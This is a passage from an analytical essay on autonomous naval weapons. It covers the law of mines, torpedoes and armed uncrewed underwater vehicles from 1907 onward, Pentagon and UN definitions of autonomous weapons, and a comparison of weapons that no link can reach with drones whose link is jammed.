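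Encapsulated torpedoes best support the claim that the missing link caused the autonomy. A submarine travelling at 10 knots takes about 13 minutes to cross the middle of a circle 4 kilometres wide, which is long enough for a capsule to report it and for someone ashore to answer. Few contacts would need a decision, and a mistake could kill an allied crew, so a navy with a hidden cable to every capsule would have had good reason to let a person approve each release. The torpedo would still have homed after leaving the capsule.

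The lack of a communication link therefore explains the loss of recall much better than it explains the invention of homing. It only partly explains the loss of recall, because the Sidewinder, an air-to-air missile that radio could reach, had no recall either. Torpedo crews can recall their weapons mostly because navies installed a wire to improve the aim, and the same wire can carry an order to stop.

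Armed uncrewed vehicles may eventually provide a clearer test of whether communication limits lead to autonomy. Excalibur's torpedo trial did not reveal whether a person could have stopped the attack, but a large vehicle could raise an antenna and request permission before firing. If navies equip such vehicles to do this and then let them attack without a reply, communication limits will no longer be enough to explain the autonomy.

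## The law of mines, torpedoes and submarines since 1907

A weapon that nobody can recall endangers passing ships, whatever the reason it is out of contact. Governments first agreed on rules for such weapons after mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 sank neutral ships. Russia and Japan had moored 3,000 to 5,000 contact mines around Port Arthur, a Russian naval base in northern China. The mooring chains corroded or wore through, especially in winter storms, and live mines drifted away. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine floated on the surface, where a lookout could see it in calm weather, but if the chain broke near the seabed, its weight kept the mine under water and out of sight.

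A US Navy memorandum enclosed with the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d'Affaires* (1906) lists 19 ships destroyed by drifting mines off China between 1904 and 1906. Twelve were from countries neutral in the Russo-Japanese War, and at least three sank in 1906, after the war had ended. In September 1905 a squadron of American warships passed the Shantung Promontory safely. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course struck a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people.

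When France proposed an international agreement, the US government supported limits on mines but not a ban. It accepted mines as legitimate if their users kept "reasonable control" over the area the mines endangered and how long they stayed dangerous. The Navy wanted to keep anchored mines because they were a cheap way to defend a long coast. It would have banned unanchored contact mines, since countries at war would disagree about what counted as a limited time. The Navy argued that if the law did allow them, they should stay live no longer than a torpedo's run and endanger no more water than a torpedo could reach.

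The memorandum also covered a fleet that fled into a harbour and had to mine the channel in a hurry, perhaps with mines that would stay live if they broke loose. The Navy answered that a country at war has no right to endanger neutrals for its own safety, and that "the belligerent's remedy is to improve his contact mine". Safety therefore had to be designed into the mine, since nobody could do much about a mine once it had drifted away.

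### What the 1907 convention requires

Delegates to the Second Hague Peace Conference adopted Hague Convention VIII on 18 October 1907. In its preamble, they conceded that they could not ban contact mines. The table summarises the main rules, based on the text published by the U.S. State Department.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mines | Must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them |
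| Anchored contact mines | Must become harmless as soon as they break loose |
| Torpedoes | Must become harmless when they have missed their mark |
| Mines off enemy coasts and ports | Forbidden if the sole object is to intercept commercial shipping |
| Safety of peaceful shipping | Users take every possible precaution and do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time |
| Danger zones | If mines are no longer under surveillance, users announce the area as soon as "military exigencies" permit |
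| After the war | Each country removes its own mines, but clears its own waters of mines the enemy anchored there, using positions the enemy provides |

Each of the first three rules requires the weapon to respond to something it can detect without a control link, such as the passing of an hour, a slack mooring cable or the end of a torpedo's run. The delegates accepted that people would lose control of these weapons, and limited how long the weapons could stay dangerous and how far they could travel. For anchored mines, they added a duty to tell ships which waters to avoid.

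A short time limit also restricts how far a live mine can drift. In a 2-knot current, a mine drifts 2 nautical miles in the hour before it becomes harmless, but it could drift up to 1,440 nautical miles if it stayed live for a month. However, the hour begins only when the user "ceases to control" the mine, and the convention does not define control. A navy could argue that a boat watching a line of drifting mines still controlled them. The American proposal to tie the limit to a torpedo's run would have left less room for argument.

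The rules for anchored mines are weaker. The convention sets no maximum life for them, and countries promise only to do their utmost to make them harmless within "a limited time". The navy that laid a minefield judges when military needs allow it to warn others. The ban on mining ports to stop merchant ships is easy to avoid, because it applies only when that is the sole purpose, and most large ports have some military use. Countries with older mines promised to convert them "as soon as possible", without a deadline. All the rules on mines cover only automatic contact mines, not the influence mines that came later.

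The convention also applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it. Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907), an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, does not list Russia as a party. Italy and the Ottoman Empire signed but never ratified, while France and Germany ratified with reservations about the rule on commercial shipping. Russia's absence was enough to keep the convention from formally applying in the First World War. Poland, the first country Germany attacked in the Second World War, had never joined either.

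### Mines in the two world wars

Countries could still follow the rules voluntarily, and some of their weapons complied. For instance, the American drifting mine from around the First World War stayed live for one hour, the maximum the convention allowed.

Other mines evidently did not comply. In September 1914 Italy, still neutral, protested to Austria-Hungary after floating mines in the Adriatic reportedly destroyed several Italian fishing boats. Austria-Hungary had ratified the convention, so the mines should have become harmless immediately if they had broken loose from their moorings, or within an hour if they had never been moored.

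The convention did little to limit where navies laid mines or how many they used. At The Hague, Britain had urged a ban on contact mines in the open sea beyond the territorial waters of the countries at war, but most delegations refused, according to sources cited in *Naval mines* (Letts, 2017). Britain and the United States later laid the North Sea barrage largely in the open sea. The US Navy then spent much of 1919 clearing its share of the mines, as the convention would have required.

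By the Second World War, the convention's wording did not cover the most important new mines, such as the influence mines that American bombers laid around Japan in Operation Starvation. Even if it had, Japan would have had to show that the mines' only purpose was to stop merchant ships to prove a violation, and warships used some of the same ports and straits.

Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, argues that the mining campaigns of both world wars show how inadequately the 1907 conference dealt with mines. This is fair as to the scale and location of minefields, but the requirements for the weapons themselves have lasted better. For example, a Mark 48 torpedo still makes its warhead safe and sinks if it leaves its search area.

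### From contact mines to general principles

After 1945 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) helped to extend the rules beyond the convention through customary international law, the practices that states follow because they accept them as legally binding. Custom can bind states that never joined a treaty.

On 22 October 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission and found 22 moored contact mines. The ICJ never established who had laid them, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned approaching ships. The two countries were at peace, so the court did not apply the 1907 convention. It relied instead on principles that included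 "elementary considerations of humanity", which it considered even more exacting in peace than in war. It also ruled that the British sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty.

The second major case followed the mining of Nicaraguan ports in early 1984, which the US government had authorised but not announced. The United States had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties from the court's jurisdiction, so the judges decided the case under customary international law. In 1986 they held that the United States had broken the law by failing to disclose the existence and location of the mines, and that the mining was an unlawful use of force.

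A duty to warn is of limited use if nobody can prove who laid a mine. USS Samuel B. Roberts struck one in the Persian Gulf in 1988, and the United States blamed Iran. Serial numbers on other mines in the area matched Iranian ones, but the ICJ still found the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive in its Oil Platforms judgment of 2003. The American memorandum of 1906 had already noted that it was impossible to fix responsibility for any particular drifting mine.

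Lawyers and naval officers have tried to fill the gaps with manuals. The San Remo Manual, published in 1995, defines a mine broadly enough to include influence mines. *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts 2014) draws four principles from it. Countries may use mines only for a legitimate military purpose, and must keep some control over them or be able to make them safe if they lose control. They must announce minefields and record where they are, so that someone can clear them after the war.

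The San Remo Manual exempts mines from the duty of notice if they can detonate only against military objectives. A navy could try to claim that exemption for an encapsulated torpedo that attacks only submarines. But neutral submarines are not military objectives, so the exemption would depend on the classifier reliably rejecting them. As in the earlier invented example, even a small error rate can produce many wrong releases.

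The Newport Manual of 2023 is a more recent restatement of the law of naval warfare. The Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025) classes both manuals as "soft law", meaning they can influence states without binding them. The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII | States that joined, and only if every country in the war has joined |
| Customary law | All states in principle, but its content is disputed |
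| ICJ judgments | The parties to each case; others treat them as strong evidence of the law |
| San Remo and Newport manuals | No state |
| National military manuals | That country's forces; they also provide evidence of its legal views |

The main dispute is over how much of the convention has become customary law. Some scholars limit the customary rules to contact mines, while the commentary to the San Remo Manual finds that practice in the first Gulf War confirmed that the convention was still valid. American and British military manuals rely on it repeatedly. A new treaty could settle the matter, but few countries supported Sweden's proposal for a protocol on naval mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

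This uncertainty affects current wars. Navies have reportedly found more than 100 mines floating in the Black Sea since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (Pedrozo, 2024, *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*). Neither Russia nor Ukraine appears on the Dutch list of parties to the 1907 convention, so a mine that breaks loose and stays live would have to violate customary law to be unlawful. The number of floating mines does not show how many were live, because a moored mine that breaks loose and disarms itself correctly may still float.

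Iran signed the 1907 convention but never ratified it, and at least some of the mines it laid in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 were influence mines, so again only customary law could apply. If US officials are right that Iran lost track of some of its mines, it cannot have kept the records that the San Remo Manual calls for and could not give ships an accurate warning.

### Submarines and the duty to rescue

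Governments took a very different approach to submarines, requiring captains to act in ways that would expose their boats to attack. Germany's submarines had sunk more than 5,000 ships in the First World War, and the sinking of the liner Lusitania alone killed 1,198 people. Britain campaigned for a ban on submarines, which the United States supported at the London Naval Conference of 1930. The conference did not agree on a ban but adopted rules for submarine use, which a protocol signed in London in 1936 confirmed.

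Under these rules, a submarine may not sink a merchant ship until it has put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. The exceptions are ships that persistently refuse to stop or actively resist a search. Lifeboats count as a place of safety only if the weather is suitable and land or another ship is near enough to make them safe.

To comply with the 1936 rule, a submarine usually had to surface and wait beside the merchant ship, which might be armed or might radio the submarine's position to enemy aircraft. The submarine therefore gave up concealment, its main advantage, during the attack. By contrast, the 1907 rule for drifting mines required only a device that disabled the mine, and the mine was still dangerous for its first hour.

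In the Second World War, submarines sank merchant ships without warning in every major theatre. In September 1942 the German submarine U-156 sank the British liner Laconia and began to rescue survivors. An American aircraft attacked it while it was towing lifeboats. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarine force, then ordered crews to stop all rescue attempts.

After the war the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg tried Dönitz. The judges declined to convict him over attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed them and told them to report submarines by radio. They did find that he had violated the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in zones Germany had declared, and by issuing the orders against rescue. He argued that rescue put submarines at risk, but the tribunal replied that a captain who could not rescue a merchant ship's crew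 should not sink the ship.

The tribunal upheld the rule on submarine warfare and found that Dönitz had broken it. But none of his ten-year prison sentence was for those breaches, because the victors had done much the same. The judges cited a 1940 British order to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited testimony from the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

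The protocol does not restrict attacks on warships in this way, but a captain still has to distinguish a warship from a civilian vessel. The Lieber Institute points out that this is becoming harder. It counts only three submarine attacks on warships between 1945 and early 2025. In at least two of them, the crew relied heavily on the periscope. HMS Conqueror came up to periscope depth at least five times while following the General Belgrano, and fired from about 2,000 yards. A captain who did that against a modern anti-submarine ship would probably not survive. The captain would instead have to identify the target by sound, in seas where traffic has quadrupled since 1992.

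The sinking of the IRIS Dena in 2026 does not test this prediction, because the crew could apparently see the ship through the periscope.

### Is an armed UUV a vessel or a weapon?

The 1936 rule was written for vessels with a crew that could stop a ship and look after survivors, while the 1907 rules were written for devices that could do neither. An armed UUV could fall under either set of rules because it navigates like a submarine and may return to port, but has no crew to rescue survivors.

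The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a country's armed forces, carries that country's external marks, is commanded by a commissioned officer and has a crew under military discipline. In wartime, warships have belligerent rights, which include attacking the enemy, searching merchant ships and enforcing a blockade.

Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, conclude that uncrewed craft might qualify as ships but cannot currently be warships. Treaty definitions of a ship vary. Some pollution treaties cover almost anything that floats, while the Convention on the Law of the Sea seems to assume that ships have crews. For a warship, one might interpret "command" to include remote control, but the requirement for a crew is much harder to reinterpret.

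In their view, this matters less than it seems. A warship can use an uncrewed craft much as it uses its own boats, provided it keeps enough control that the warship itself is exercising the right. An armed craft is also a "means of warfare", so a country may use it wherever it could lawfully use a torpedo, missile or mine. Its users still have to direct it at lawful targets. They could not lawfully send one that attacks every ship it meets into a port that merchant ships also use, but they could program one to attack only submarines with the acoustic signature of an enemy class.

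Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, are less willing to rely on the wording to settle the question. The definition of a warship dates from another 1907 convention, on converting merchant ships into warships, whose drafters had no reason to consider ships without crews. Nasu and Letts expect the answer to depend on how states classify autonomous craft and whether other states agree. They set out what would follow from each classification without arguing for one.

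Classifying an armed UUV as an ordinary ship could therefore give it less freedom to attack than classifying it as a weapon. Nasu and Letts argue that if it were a ship but not a warship, it could use force only in self-defence, unless a warship launched it and kept sufficient control. An XLUUV that leaves from a pier and spends weeks out of contact would not meet that condition. If it were a weapon, it would not have to, just as the US Army's shore-controlled mines did not have to be fired from a warship.

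A navy might still prefer to call an underwater vehicle a ship in peacetime, because ships have a right of innocent passage through another country's territorial waters, though underwater vehicles must surface to use it. Torpedoes and mines have no such right, and their presence without permission violates the coastal country's sovereignty. After China seized an American underwater vehicle in 2016, the US government described it as a "sovereign immune vessel". Nasu and Letts think China had no right to take it whether or not it was a ship, since it was government property.

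A country could therefore be tempted to call the same craft a vessel in peacetime and a weapon in war. Other countries would have good reason to object, especially if they could not tell whether a craft in their waters was armed.

Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, examine the ethics of treating an armed UUV as a vessel or as a weapon. If an enemy ship surrenders after a submarine has fired a torpedo at it, they regard the sinking as a tragedy but not a crime. But it is a war crime for a warship to fire on an enemy that has already surrendered. An armed UUV classed as a vessel would therefore need to recognise surrender before attacking. If it were classed as a weapon, the officer who released it would be judged on what was known at the time of release. Sparrow and Lucas doubt that this reasoning still works when days pass between release and attack, as they easily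 could with an XLUUV.

Schmitt and Goddard consider surrender a smaller problem, because the law protects only an enemy whose surrender is evident to the other side. They add that the user must recall or redirect an uncrewed craft "if to do so is feasible". Without a control link the user could not do either, so the duty would disappear in the cases where the craft is least able to judge for itself. A navy could also reduce its obligations by leaving out a link it could have fitted.

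Sparrow and Lucas offer a counterargument based on attackers' duty to take all feasible precautions. What is feasible depends partly on the risk to the attackers' own people. A UUV has no crew to endanger, so it might have to use active sonar, surface to identify a target, or even wait for a person's approval. On the strictest version of this view, a fully autonomous attack would be unethical. But they also argue that a precaution that would probably destroy the vehicle may not be feasible in any useful sense, and that losing the vehicle could endanger friendly forces that depend on it.

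They apply similar reasoning to rescue. Nobody expects a cruise missile to pick up survivors, and presumably nobody would expect it of a small single-use UUV. A large vehicle that people regard as a vessel could carry inflatable life rafts or emergency beacons, even if it could not take anyone aboard. Since stopping to help would not put a crew at risk, the duty to help might be stronger than for a crewed submarine. Navies would resist, because a beacon could reveal the vehicle's position.

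The table sets out the main differences between the two classifications.

| Question | Armed UUV as a warship | Armed UUV as a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| May it attack? | Yes, with a warship's belligerent rights | Yes, if its user directs it at lawful targets |
| May it enter foreign territorial waters in peacetime? | Yes, on the surface and in innocent passage | Not without permission |
| Who has to notice a surrender? | The vehicle or whoever commands it | The user, before release and afterwards if recall is feasible |
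| Does it have to help survivors? | Probably, if it has the means | Probably not |
| Do the 1907 rules matter? | Only for the torpedoes or mines it carries | Possibly for the whole vehicle |

The bottom row raises a practical difficulty. Nasu and Letts suggest that a single-use craft is likely to count as a torpedo, while one that returns for reuse is not. By that test, Anduril's Copperhead-M munition would probably be a torpedo and Excalibur would not, although the Mark 48 that Excalibur fired clearly was. A torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target, but it is hard to say when a vehicle that can search for weeks has missed.

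Sparrow and Lucas find the drifting mine a closer comparison. Governments restricted drifting mines even though any one mine was unlikely to hit any one ship, because the danger discouraged people from using the sea. A roaming armed UUV might have the same effect, however accurate it was. The strongest evidence against this is the lack of protest over CAPTOR, but that weapon was moored, threatened only submarines and had not killed any civilians. Sparrow and Lucas expect governments eventually to accept armed UUVs, as they accepted submarines, but conclude that the vehicles must be able to make themselves harmless on command or after a set period. A timer like those in mines could disarm a vehicle after a set period without a communication link.

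Nasu and Letts look for a compromise between naval powers and coastal countries, in which a coastal country might allow an armed UUV through its waters if its targeting system was switched off. This would be hard to verify, because the coastal country could see that a vehicle had surfaced, but not whether its targeting software was running. Nasu and Letts also urge governments to agree before the vehicles are in wide use, since countries rarely give up a weapon that has proved its value.

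## Whether today's definitions of autonomous weapons cover torpedoes and mines

An armed UUV that counts in law as a weapon may also count as an autonomous weapon, and so may some of the torpedoes and mines that navies have used for decades. Under most official definitions, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) finds versions of this test in the definitions of the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, and notes that it covers mundane systems that have existed for decades as well as futuristic ones. Governments can still exempt weapons by name, and the United States exempts mines.

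### Five weapons and the common test

A torpedo becomes active at launch, and a mine becomes active when its arming delay ends. After that, all five weapons considered here can attack without human intervention, so whether the definitions cover them depends on whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

When a submarine crew detects a lone ship and fires at it, the crew has clearly chosen the target before launch, and the torpedo only has to find that ship again. A Mark 48 torpedo ranks the contacts its sonar detects and pursues the most likely one, so if a second ship is close by, the software may end up choosing between them.

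Read literally, the test is broader and covers any weapon that *can* select a target. A Mark 48 can do so however carefully its crew aims. Nearly every modern homing torpedo would then count as an autonomous weapon on every shot, even when fired at a lone warship the crew had watched through a periscope. It is more useful to look at how the crew uses the torpedo in a particular attack.

If the crew sends the same torpedo to search an area where it only suspects an enemy, the torpedo selects the target, and the attack is autonomous on either reading. An intact guidance wire does not change this unless the crew uses it to pick the target. The US definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as they could attack without the operator. A wire can therefore give the crew much more control over an attack that still counts as autonomous.

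The influence mine is the hardest case. Its selection is crude, but it meets the test. A mine tuned to large, slow propellers will explode near a freighter but not near a speedboat, and no person makes that decision. One could object that this is too simple to call selection, because the mine explodes when the first ship satisfies its firing rule instead of choosing among several. But if selecting meant comparing candidates, even CAPTOR would not select when a single submarine passed.

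CAPTOR easily meets this definition. The Navy chose a class of submarine and a stretch of water, and the capsule's classifier selected the particular submarine. A UUV that fires on its own classification also selects its target, but does so while moving. If the vehicle reported a contact and waited for an operator to approve the attack, the operator would be selecting the target.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

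The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, as first issued in 2012, applied to guided munitions that could select targets independently. It did not apply to mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides manually (its examples were laser- and wire-guided munitions).

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023, keeps all these exclusions. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls it the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original. Neither version defines mines or gives a reason for excluding them.

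The main consequence of being covered is a senior review, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as an addition to the standard weapons review. Three top officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the forces use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

The exclusion for wire-guided munitions fits some torpedoes better than others. The nuclear Mark 45 had no homing system, so its crew had to guide it manually all the way. The Mark 48 also has a wire, but it can search and attack without one. It is exempt if the exclusion depends on the presence of a wire. But the wording suggests that the exclusion depends on manual guidance, in which case the Mark 48 is exempt at most while somebody is steering it.

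The directive has a separate category, semi-autonomous weapons, for torpedoes that home by themselves. Weapons in this category normally do not need senior review and are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The category includes munitions that lock on after launch, if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on.

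The directive sets no minimum for that probability. In an invented example, a torpedo's seeker can detect every ship within 2 kilometres of the point where it switches on, an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of one per 100 square kilometres, the chance that at least one of them is in range is

1 − e^(−12.6/100) ≈ 12%

If the torpedo instead searches a 10-by-10-kilometre square, the chance that it meets at least one other ship rises to 63%. The crew could reasonably call the first shot semi-autonomous but would struggle to justify that label for the second. The directive sets no threshold at which the classification changes.

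The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. Under a definition added in 2023, that group can be a particular flotilla but not a type of target. A crew that programs a torpedo to attack any submarine of a given class has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense, and neither has a navy that loads a class's acoustic signature into a moored capsule.

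The 2023 version also dropped a rule about lost communications. Since 2012, the department had required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not attack targets of their own choosing if the link failed. This rule would have mattered greatly for an armed UUV, which spends most of its time out of contact. Dropping it may have made little practical difference, because officials could approve exceptions under the old version, and under the new one a vehicle designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so needs senior review. But the directive no longer explicitly prohibits semi-autonomous weapons from picking new targets when they lose their link.

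Older torpedoes mostly avoided the review because of their age. The Mark 48 had been in service for four decades when the directive first appeared. Modifying an unreviewed weapon does require senior review if the result is an autonomous weapon, so the new fibre-guided Mod 8 might need one, depending on whether the department regards searching an area as one of the torpedo's intended uses. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons could act fully autonomously, but the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous purely through doctrine and policy.

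The table compares the common test, applied to how people use each weapon, with the 2023 directive.

| Weapon | Who selects the vessel | Common test | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torpedo fired at a detected ship | The crew, if no other vessel is near | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| Torpedo sent to search an area | The torpedo | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless the wire exempts it |
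| Influence mine | The mine | Autonomous, but crude | Excluded |
| CAPTOR | The capsule | Autonomous | Excluded, if it counts as a mine |
| UUV that fires on its own classification | The vehicle | Autonomous | Autonomous; needs senior review |

### The overdue update

In the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the 2023 directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. By early December the department had not published a replacement, so the 2023 text was still the latest public version. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the department is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 2027.

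Trump's memorandum requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can do either with a submerged weapon that has no communications link. If officials carry this requirement into the new directive, they will have to exempt such weapons or accept limits set before release as a substitute.

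CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank, proposes a broader definition that would count the software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon itself. Reviewers of an armed UUV would then have to examine the vehicle's targeting software as well as the torpedo. Mines would be unaffected as long as they remained excluded. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a House committee's draft defence bill would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive, while the Senate's version sets out more detailed rules whose passage is uncertain.

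### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

The ICRC's test is much like the Pentagon's but does not exempt mines, which the ICRC has described as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The ICRC is concerned that users of autonomous weapons do not know exactly what the weapons will strike, or when and where. That concern plainly applies to someone who lays an influence mine or sends a torpedo to search an area, but much less to a crew that fires at a lone ship it has identified.

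The 2025 draft from the UN expert group in Geneva would count a weapon as autonomous even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets, so loading a target signature into a mine such as CAPTOR would not exclude it. But the group's mandate covers "emerging technologies", and a government could argue that mines and homing torpedoes do not qualify because they have existed for decades. That argument would be weaker for a capsule that a navy first ordered in 2022.

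Whether mines count as autonomous weapons could matter a good deal. At consultations in early 2026, one delegation wanted to prohibit systems that are unpredictable or do not allow meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. If such a ban covered mines, navies would find it hard to defend randomly set ship counters, which are meant to make it unpredictable which passing ship will set off a mine.

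The convention's existing protocol on mines covers mines on land and on beaches but expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea, so governments cannot rely on it to regulate them.

The talks have not produced a binding definition. During a session in March 2026, support for negotiating on the basis of the chair's draft grew from over 40 states to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of states in the consensus at 128. But the report contains elements for a possible agreement, which countries could interpret differently. Turkey put its own understanding of them on record before the group adopted the report, according to another United Nations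 transcript.

*You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the November review conference only extended the talks until 2028, after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Each government can therefore decide for itself, until at least 2028, whether its mines and torpedoes are autonomous weapons.

### Hammerhead and the exclusion for mines

The Pentagon has not said why it excluded mines from its policy. It may have judged that older weapons already have adequate rules and that a policy written for new software would add only paperwork. Or people may be so used to mines that they no longer think of them as weapons that select their own targets.

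The argument that existing rules are adequate is good for munitions that a person steers and reasonable for simple mines. The 1907 rules may not cover influence mines, but engineers can fully describe what makes a basic magnetic mine fire, so a review meant to catch unexpected software behaviour would probably find little.

Hammerhead, the moored capsule that classifies a passing submarine and releases a homing torpedo at it, is a much harder case. The older rules on mines and torpedoes set no standard for how reliably a capsule must distinguish an enemy submarine from a neutral one, which is its most important decision. The Pentagon's directive does address such decisions, but Hammerhead is exempt from it. The table shows how some of the directive's requirements would apply without the exemption.

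| Requirement in the 2023 directive | What it would mean for Hammerhead |
|---|---|
| Attacks stay within the intended time and area; otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator | A timer and a fixed mooring could do much of this, but without a link the capsule could not ask |
| The design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | The Navy would have to consider how often the classifier accepts the wrong vessel |
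| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Tests would have to include decoys and submarines that had altered their sound |
| Fast reprogramming to correct unintended behaviour | Easy for a capsule in storage; for a moored one, possible only by link or recovery |
| Clear procedures for switching functions off, and feedback on the weapon's status | Impossible after laying without some kind of link |

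The Navy may already meet several of these requirements through its ordinary testing or a secret acoustic link, but the exclusion means senior officials do not have to ask whether it does.

Under the directive, whether a weapon needs senior review can depend on whether it is called a mine or a vehicle. Suppose the Navy put Hammerhead's sensors, software and torpedo into an XLUUV and parked it on the same patch of seabed. The weapon would select targets in the same way, but as an armed vehicle it would need senior review. It would also be easier to control, because it could leave when the war ended or surface for new orders. The directive would therefore require more scrutiny for the version that people could recall. This suggests that the exclusion of mines reflects habit rather than a judgment about risk.

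Hammerhead itself may not be exempt. One could treat the capsule as a mine and the torpedo inside it as a guided munition that can select targets, a type of weapon the directive covers. The torpedo would not qualify as semi-autonomous, because no operator would have chosen its target. Outsiders cannot easily find out which view the Navy takes. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

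Excluding mines may also have reduced scrutiny less than it appears to. Breaking Defense reports that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson in 2019, no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review. If hardly any weapons need that review, exempting mines changes little in practice. Mines have also received legal attention through the 1907 convention and the court cases over unannounced minefields, though those rules and cases concerned warnings and drifting mines, not a mine's ability to recognise its target.

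The familiarity explanation therefore fits Hammerhead better, although the older rules may be enough for simpler mines. The Pentagon could separate Hammerhead from those mines by limiting the exclusion to mines that explode where they lie. It would then have to decide whether to exclude weapons in between, such as China's rocket-firing EM-52. Hammerhead deliveries are due to continue until late 2028, so the overdue update could still bring at least some of the capsules under review before the Navy lays them.

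## An impossible link compared with a jammed one

An undersea weapon that no control link can reach and a drone whose link is jammed are out of contact for different reasons, and the difference affects who decides that the machine will choose the target. An army whose drones keep losing contact could still cite naval weapons as precedents, since the Pentagon's directive excludes mines and navies have used homing torpedoes for more than eighty years. It could argue that if a navy may let a weapon select its own targets because no link can reach it, an army should be allowed to let a drone do so when an enemy jams its link.

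| Question | No link can exist | An enemy jams the link |
|---|---|---|
| Do the users know before release? | Yes, for a mine or a long submerged mission | They know it may happen, but not when, where or for how long |
| Can the enemy cause it at will? | Mostly not | Yes |
| Can contact return during the mission? | Only if the weapon comes near the surface or another platform comes close | Yes, if the jamming stops or the weapon leaves the area |
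| Can the weapon wait or go back? | A mine can wait, a torpedo can do neither, and a UUV can do both | Often, but an aircraft cannot wait long |
| Could a better link solve the problem? | Rarely, and often at the cost of concealment | Often, over short distances |

Officers who lay an influence mine know that nobody will be able to correct it, so they can choose a quieter stretch of water, set a shorter timer or decide not to use the mine. A drone crew usually expects at launch to stay in control. But if the drone's software takes over target selection whenever the link fails, nobody knows at launch whether a person or the machine will choose the target.

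Jamming also gives the enemy some influence over what the weapon does. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that jams Russian drones. Some of the drones fly on, while others turn back towards the last place they had a stable signal. Those that turn back head forward again when the jamming stops, so the unit can switch the jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. For a time, the unit could also send a false command that made a drone disconnect from its operator and fall to the ground.

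An enemy could exploit a drone that attacks on its own in a similar way. By choosing where to jam, the enemy would choose where the drone started looking for targets, which might be over a village. An enemy has fewer such opportunities at sea. Ships can keep a UUV from surfacing to report, but nobody can turn seawater's absorption of radio on and off.

A drone that flies on after losing its link may be heading for a stored position or following a vehicle that its operator has already picked out, much as a torpedo continues towards a chosen ship after its wire breaks. It resembles a mine only if it has no chosen target and searches for one. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed forces have used drones capable of independent strikes in some instances but not widely.

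Armed forces can also avoid jamming by using a better link. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin glass fibre, as some torpedoes do, so there is no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The drone has to carry the spool, which limits its range and payload (Dekoder, *Glasfaser-Drohne*, 2026). A Chinese company is reportedly selling reels of up to 100 kilometres in Russia (Safronov, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, 2026), but that does not prove a drone can carry one that far in combat.

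Fibre-optic cable is no help to drones that fly many hundreds of kilometres. On shorter missions, though, an army that lets jammed drones choose their own targets cannot simply claim that physics forced it to, because it could often have controlled them over fibre, which the enemy cannot jam.

### Which limits survive

In a joint study by the Red Cross and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin and colleagues proposed three kinds of control: controls on the weapon, controls on its environment and human supervision. The table shows which of them remain possible in each condition.

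| Limit | Kind | No link can exist | An enemy jams the link |
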